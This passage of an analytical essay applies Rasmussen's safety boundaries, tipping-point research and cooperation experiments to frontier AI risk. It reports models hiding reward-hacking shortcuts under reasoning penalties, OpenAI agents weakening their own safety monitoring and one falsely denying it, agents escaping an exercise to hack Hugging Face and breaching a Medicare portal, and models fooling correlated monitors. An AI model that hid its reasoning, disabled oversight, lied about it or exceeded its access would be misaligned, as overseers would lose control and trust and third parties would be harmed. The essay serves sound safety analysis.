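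The run was small and not part of any product, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. Google compared it with a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty likely caused the change.

As at Texas City, the figure on display improved while the hazard grew. But the refinery's injury rate had never tracked the hazard, whereas the written reasoning at Google tracked it fairly well until training put pressure on it. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer should keep at least one indicator that plays no part in training and compare it with the others. Google noticed the problem because it checked the finished solutions as well as the reasoning.

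Written reasoning may be getting less informative even without such mistakes. AISI defines a system as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make this possible across AISI's tests of new models, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Developers could treat monitorability as a safeguard indicator, set a minimum for it, and give any model that falls below the minimum less freedom to act.

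### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

The central question about any set of indicators is whether they would look different if the danger were greater. In October 2026, METR applied this question to Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

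Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of the safeguards and the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

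The review was relatively lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. More access might have resolved some of the doubts, though it doesn't always. METR had more access for its assessment of automated research, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

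The structure of Anthropic's argument helps explain the doubts. Anthropic concluded that it was "very unlikely" that a model was severely misaligned across many situations without anyone knowing. It based this on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it had trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It judged that no line on its own supported a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and that two supported only "somewhat unlikely".

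Combining several moderate pieces of evidence into a strong conclusion is reasonable if they fail independently, as with the safety barriers in a chemical plant. If each of the four pieces of evidence cuts the odds of a hidden problem in half, together they cut the odds 16-fold. But if models can recognise tests, the evidence from earlier models and from current tests could both be wrong for the same reason, and the combined case would be much weaker. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that abilities or behaviour change suddenly as models grow.

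Developers can test their methods for finding dangerous faults by training a model with a known hidden fault and asking a team that doesn't know what the fault is to find it. In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, three of four teams succeeded, and the fourth had less access to the model and its training data. If developers repeated this with each new generation of models and published how often the teams failed, outsiders could estimate how much danger the methods miss. Planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, so even a perfect record wouldn't prove that a model is safe.

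METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic also limits how long the agreement can last. If the risk was low mainly because the July models could not do enough damage, that becomes less reassuring each time ability doubles. At one doubling every 4.3 months, models would be more than twice as capable by early December. Until the evidence about safeguards and behaviour is strong enough to support the conclusion without relying on the models' limited abilities, each "low risk" verdict should have an expiry date, and the company should have to renew it before widening a model's access.

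## Hazards that cannot be learned by crossing the boundary

People often discover that they have misjudged a hazard by going slightly too far. A new driver brakes late on a wet road, feels the car slide and leaves a longer gap from then on. Rasmussen relied partly on lessons like this, because the last part of his remedy gives people an opportunity to learn to cope with the boundary. Some AI hazards might not allow such a lesson. The argument has three steps:

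1. People learn where a boundary lies, and how to behave near it, by touching it and recovering.
2. Some AI hazards may allow no recovery.
3. For those hazards, people cannot learn to cope with the boundary, so this part of the remedy fails.

The argument's first step is too strong, because people can learn to avoid a hazard without experiencing it. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and many never have one in flight. People also learn from theory and from other people's accidents. They learn more slowly and less reliably without direct experience, so the argument still shows that the remedy needs a substitute for it.

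The second step depends on who has to recover. The shipping industry could learn from the accident at Zeebrugge, even though the people who died there could not. An accident ends learning only if it kills the people who would have corrected the mistake or takes away their power to correct it.

| Failure | What people could still put right |
|---|---|
| A model gives one user dangerous instructions | The company can repair the filter and close the account |
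| An AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital's network | Engineers can restore the network, though patients may have died |
| Thieves copy a model's weights | Nobody can recall the copies, but others can prepare defences |
| A model helps someone start a pandemic | Survivors could prevent a second one |
| An AI system becomes able to resist every attempt to stop it | Perhaps nothing |

The argument applies fully only to the last row. Society could learn from stolen weights or a pandemic, but the first such event might kill millions of people.

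### Three classes of hazard

Rasmussen sorted hazards by how often accidents happen and how much harm each one does. Small accidents, such as injuries on building sites, happen often enough that a company's managers can count them to see whether a change has helped. Hotel fires and train collisions do more harm and happen less often. After each one, investigators study what happened and engineers add defences against a recurrence.

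A nuclear meltdown belongs to a third class of accidents, which are so harmful that society will accept them only very rarely. Rasmussen plotted the acceptable frequency of accidents against their harm as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where an accident that does ten times the harm is acceptable a tenth as often. If a society tolerated 100 accidents a year that killed one person each, then by this line it would also tolerate an accident that killed 10,000 people once a century, and one that killed all eight billion people once in 80 million years. The line describes what mature societies seem to accept, and doesn't show that they are right to accept it.

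Designers cannot wait to learn from accidents this rare, so they have to predict how an accident would unfold, build several independent defences and calculate the chance that all of them fail together. The defences fail together too rarely for anyone to measure how often it happens, but staff can test each one separately.

Suppose a plant has three independent defences, and each must fail no more than once in 100 demands. Staff can show this for one defence, with 95% confidence, by testing it about 300 times without a failure. All three would then fail together at most once in a million demands. Staff would need about three million trials to demonstrate that figure directly.

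The assumptions behind the prediction then become the plant's operating limits. Rasmussen added that staff can keep the risk analysis up to date with data they collect during operation. The third class shows that people can manage a hazard without first suffering the worst accident. But nuclear engineers revised their predictions after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so they learned partly from experience.

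### Two conditions that AI only partly meets

This approach requires a well-defined hazard and defences that staff can test one at a time. Misuse of a model to make a known biological weapon comes fairly close to meeting both requirements. Specialists can list the stages of an attack, and a developer can test each filter with thousands of dangerous requests.

Loss of control is much harder to define. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that the harm from most engineering failures has a known limit. A bridge collapse can kill everyone on the bridge, but it won't kill a billion people. Frontier AI developers don't know the corresponding limit for their own work. The essay appears in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, and represents only its authors'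 views.

The field has no settled way to handle such a hazard. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report a lack of stable scientific consensus and attribute it to the pace of technological change. They also warn that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management methods.

Defences tested separately may still fail together. A capable model acting against its developer might mislead a monitor, persuade an engineer and behave well in tests, all for the same purpose. If a shared weakness defeats all three defences once in 1,000 demands, the combined failure rate is at least one in 1,000, however well each defence does in its own tests. That is a thousand times the rate calculated for independent defences.

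Häggström makes the related objection that testing a model for danger is largely circular and therefore, strictly speaking, useless. Evaluators can trust the results only if the model is unable or unwilling to deceive them, which is part of what the tests are meant to establish. Calling the tests useless goes too far, because evaluators can look for deception in several ways, such as examining a model's internal activity or planting opportunities to cheat. But if the checks share a weakness, a model could fool them all, and nobody has shown that their weaknesses differ.

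### Calculating a danger that nobody has met

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström recounts that three of them studied the problem and concluded that this was very unlikely. In their report, dated 1946, they still regretted "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and called for further work. Their conclusion was correct, but they could not have tested it safely.

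In 1954, scientists at the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release about six megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists made this error even though the physics was well understood by the standards of most fields.

Predictive models of AI risk have far weaker foundations, especially for loss of control. Häggström compares the 1946 report with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and released it even though it said that more research was needed.

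Collman and colleagues want developers to put numbers on their uncertainty even when the numbers are guesses. They cite NASA, which often publishes both its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. They want developers to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous ability, failing to detect it, and failing to provide an adequate safeguard. Their review covers frameworks from 2023 to early 2025, and companies have since replaced some of them.

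Any one of these three failures can leave a danger uncontrolled, because the steps don't back each other up as layers of defence do. A developer that never thinks of a danger, for example, won't test for it or build a safeguard against it. If each failure has an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 27%. Writing out this calculation would not make the 10% figures accurate, but it would show that a company can't claim a tiny overall risk just because it is fairly good at each step.

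### Small copies of the hazard

A developer can build a weaker version of a hazard and let staff cross its boundary repeatedly. For example, it could put an agent on a closed network, instruct it to copy itself, and ask the duty team to find and delete every copy. The team would learn which alarms work and how long the search takes. Such a drill is closer to Rasmussen's idea of practice near the boundary than a written risk model is.

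Lessons from a drill may not carry over to stronger models. Engineers build flight simulators from measurements of real aircraft, and the simulators become less reliable outside the conditions test pilots have flown in. Similarly, a drill with today's agent shows how the team copes with that agent. A system that could permanently escape control would have to be able to defeat the team, and any version that is safe to practise on lacks that ability.

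Making the exercise more realistic also makes it more dangerous. An agent needs real tools and valuable targets to behave as it would outside the exercise, but with them its actions may have real effects. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a safety exercise. A developer should strengthen containment before making an exercise more realistic, and start with models that could do only limited harm if it lost control of them for a few hours.

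### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. It lets people learn about the real system, including dangers nobody thought to put in a model or a drill. Collman and colleagues describe how oil companies investigate accidents and near misses to turn "unknown" risks, which the organisation had not expected, into "known" ones, which managers must either address with a plan or formally accept.

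AI developers now have many such events to study. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Four days later the company described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said the agents might just have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

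The monitoring cases show that an agent can remove a defence during ordinary work. An engineer calculating the chance that several safeguards will fail together therefore has a specific reason to doubt that the safeguards are independent.

A count of near misses is much less useful than the details of each one. Nineteen cases would be alarming in a thousand agent runs but might be impressive in a billion, and the count alone doesn't show how many runs there were. As in a refinery, the count also depends on how willing staff are to report problems. Aviation partly solved this by giving pilots limited protection from penalties when they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes, and AI companies could protect their engineers in the same way.

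Slow reporting also makes an incident less useful to learn from. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". At the pace METR estimated in January, models' time horizons would have grown by about 60% in those three months, so other organisations would have been learning from a weaker agent than those they were about to face.

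Near misses may also stop just when the danger becomes serious. A clumsy agent gets caught, but a more capable one might wait until it could succeed. A year without incidents could therefore mean that the safeguards are working or that the models have become better at avoiding detection.

### Setting the limit at the safe end of the range

If nobody can find the exact boundary, people can stop where they are still fairly confident of being safe. Earth scientists apply this idea in the planetary boundaries framework, which covers nine processes that keep conditions on Earth stable, including the climate, fresh water and the ozone layer. For most of them, scientists estimate a range in which serious damage becomes increasingly likely, and set the boundary at the safe end of that range. The distance between the boundary and the more dangerous levels allows for error and gives society time to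 react.

For carbon dioxide, the range runs from 350 to 450 parts per million. PBScience's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) puts the 2025 concentration at 423, almost three-quarters of the way through. It also found that people had crossed seven of the nine boundaries. The ozone layer, one of the two exceptions, is slowly recovering because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, so damage to a system can sometimes be reversed.

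Scientists can choose a safe level for carbon dioxide because the climate was stable for more than 10,000 years at concentrations lower than today's. AI has no comparable record, because people have used each frontier model for only months before its successor arrived. A lack of disasters in those months is weak evidence that the successor will be safe.

AI also moves through its uncertain range much faster than carbon dioxide, which rises by two or three parts per million a year and takes decades to cross its range. Suppose experts believe that some dangerous ability will appear somewhere between 10 and 100 times the effective training scale of today's models, so the precautionary limit is 10 times today's scale. If that scale grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer will reach the limit in about a year and the top of the range about a year later. The precautionary limit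 gives society time to react only if development slows down once it reaches that limit.

For new synthetic substances, scientists have no range, so they set the boundary at zero releases of substances that haven't been adequately tested for safety. These substances may be the closest parallel to a new kind of AI model. An advantage of this boundary is that nobody needs to know how much of a substance would be too much. But PBScience reports that companies release thousands of inadequately tested substances each year, so the boundary has had little effect on what they do. Setting a limit at the safe end also means asking people to give up something valuable to avoid a danger that might lie much further away. Economists have tested how groups respond when asked to do this.

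### Why an uncertain threshold weakens cooperation

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common pot, and another €20 that they could not spend. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pot earned each player 5 cents, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

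The players first proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. In half of the groups, the players knew that they needed 150 chips in total, so each player's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Of these 20 groups, 18 avoided the loss. In the other half, a computer chose a threshold between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had paid. These 20 groups bought fewer than 80 chips on average, and none avoided the loss. Sixteen of them bought too few to reach even the lowest possible threshold.

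Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. When the loss varied between €10 and €20 but the threshold was known, all ten groups succeeded. To avoid a catastrophe, people needed to know where it began but not how bad it would be.

The players' incentives explain the difference. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 and the group is already inside that range, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The buyer gains 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 that every chip earns, but an expensive chip costs €1. The ten players together gain €2, so they would all be better off if everybody paid, but each player does better by leaving the expense to others.

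In general, a player who expects the others to pay their share should also pay if

width of the uncertain range ≤ loss ÷ (cost of an expensive chip − its direct return to the buyer)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with 500 students, with ten groups in each of five conditions.

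| Threshold | Width of range | Groups that certainly avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 |

The six unsuccessful groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping, while no group in the third row escaped. Cooperation therefore broke down quite abruptly, close to where the theory predicted. The results for the first and last rows match those from 2012, so the two papers may share some groups, and adding their samples together could count those groups twice.

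A warning halfway through might help. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), in which 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six. Most groups at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others between $108 and $132.

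Only the narrow warning significantly raised contributions. If the threshold had been $120, the middle of every range, 70% of the groups with that warning would have succeeded, compared with 30% of those with no warning. With ten groups in each condition, this difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning reached $132, the safe end of their range, which would have guaranteed success for $22 a player.

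Cooperation could be harder for AI companies than for these players because a company may expect to earn billions by going further, whereas the students gained only the value of a few chips by crossing the threshold. It could also be easier, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they deal with one another and with governments repeatedly. The experiments are better evidence about why uncertainty weakens cooperation than about how often AI companies would cooperate.

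Governments can avoid some of the problem by agreeing on a precise limit of their own and punishing anyone who exceeds it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such enforcement and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer. A limit on the computing power used in training could work the same way.

### Warning signals before a tipping point

Waiting for better information is another possible response to uncertainty. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann et al., 2018) studies a game in which a shared loss could occur more than once. Waiting succeeded only if players knew when they had to act and could still prevent the loss by acting then. Waiting is therefore more likely to work if a system gives reliable signs before it changes.

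A tipping point is a point at which a small further change moves a system into a different state, as when a clear lake turns murky or a fishery collapses. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* notes that such changes can be difficult or impossible to reverse in the time that matters to the people managing the system.

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which researchers call critical slowing down. A simple model shows what they look for. Suppose a system's distance from its normal state follows

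next distance = a × current distance + a random disturbance

where a is between 0 and 1. The variance of the distance is the variance of the disturbances divided by 1 − a². If a is 0.5, a disturbance shrinks by half in one step. If a rises to 0.9, halving takes between six and seven steps, and the variance becomes about four times as large. Researchers therefore watch for rising variance and for successive measurements becoming more alike, known as autocorrelation.

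The best-studied case is the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north, which might collapse, according to climate models. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) combines observations with simulations and concludes that the system may be approaching a tipping point faster than projected. It cautions against using such warning signals to calculate a date for the tipping point.

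Other researchers have tested the signals on simulated collapses, where they know the outcome. *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023) found no consistent rise in variance or autocorrelation before the collapse, and over longer periods both fell. A measure of how the currents transport fresh water was more promising. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) examined 50,000 simulated records that ended in collapse. The standard signals had no predictive skill 200 years ahead, and the records looked like those without a collapse until shortly before the tipping point.

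The signals can also appear when no critical transition is approaching. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals but never have a critical transition. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found that the method was of limited use for real lakes.

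False alarms can outnumber true ones when transitions are rare. Suppose a signal appears in 80% of systems that are about to tip and in 10% of those that are not. If one system in 50 is about to tip, only about 14% of the alarms will be correct. A government that acted on every alarm would usually be acting unnecessarily, but if it ignored them all it would miss most of its chances to prevent a collapse.

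*Predicting tipping points* (2026) distinguishes systems that tip because conditions pass a critical level from those that tip because of a random shock or because conditions change in a way the system can't follow. Critical slowing down precedes the first kind of tipping. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) found that critical slowing down has limited use as a warning in systems under rapid pressure, because it doesn't reflect how the pressure will change. The paper proposes a signal that combines the system's current state with the expected future pressure.

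Even a correct warning may not show what will follow. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) models a system with tipping points in two regions. The warning signals varied with the quantity measured, so it was hard to tell whether a partial or full collapse was coming, or when.

All these methods need long records of a system that stays much the same, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months. But a developer could still measure recovery by recording how long its staff take to notice and contain each misbehaving agent. If that time rose from ten minutes to two hours over a year, the company would have a reason to slow down, even though the figure couldn't show how far away a disaster was. The company would also have to check whether harder incidents or staff shortages explained the rise.

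### Whether the first serious failure could be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in 2022 that developers must correctly align the first dangerously intelligent AI system, because a failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. Collman and colleagues likewise think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with the field's present level of understanding. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and have a way to avoid those they can't yet detect. Collman and colleagues found that companies' frameworks mostly deal with avoiding detectable hazards and largely neglect those that can't yet be detected.

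Others expect AI failures to be more gradual and easier to correct. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society adopts powerful tools slowly enough to adapt to many of their dangers, and that policy should aim mainly at resilience. Their argument is more convincing for AI that harms people through wide use, such as automated fraud, than for a single system that becomes dangerous inside a company before anyone else has adopted it.

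The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that there may be a first critical attempt that has to succeed, but he thought developers can learn something from earlier failures. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones.

The events of 2026 give each side some support. As people who expect recoverable failures would predict, OpenAI's agents misbehaved before they could do lasting damage, and the company could study what they had done. But correcting visible failures may leave hidden ones in place, so a company that removes every failure it can see may wrongly conclude that its model is safe. When Google accidentally penalised a model for writing about its shortcuts, the model mentioned them less and took more of them without saying so.

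Developers could test how well lessons carry over from one model to the next. Before training a new model, a company could publish a forecast of how the model will misbehave, based on earlier models, and then compare the forecast with what happens. If the forecasts succeeded over several generations, there would be more reason to trust gradual learning. If new kinds of failure kept appearing, the minefield comparison would look more accurate. This test can't settle the matter, because even a long run of successful forecasts could end with a model that could hide its behaviour.

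In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for warnings to persuade the rest of the world to act. A long grey zone lies between those two moments. He argues that companies can't count on one visible line to serve both purposes, though he doesn't claim that a point of no return is impossible.

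Karnofsky also rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless companies adopt dramatically better safety measures than anyone is now on course for. If that view is right, a modest improvement in a company's filters or security hardly changes humanity's prospects. Karnofsky thinks such improvements do reduce the risk, and he wants safety policies to produce as many as possible. People who hold the first view therefore favour stopping until the field understands the hazard much better, while he favours making many smaller improvements as development continues.

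A developer can decide how cautious to be about a particular step without settling this dispute, because some steps are much easier to reverse than others. A fairly modest safety argument is enough to let a hundred employees try a new model on an isolated network, since the developer can end the trial the same day. It should demand much stronger evidence before letting a model run the research that produces its successor, because a mistake at that step might be impossible to correct.
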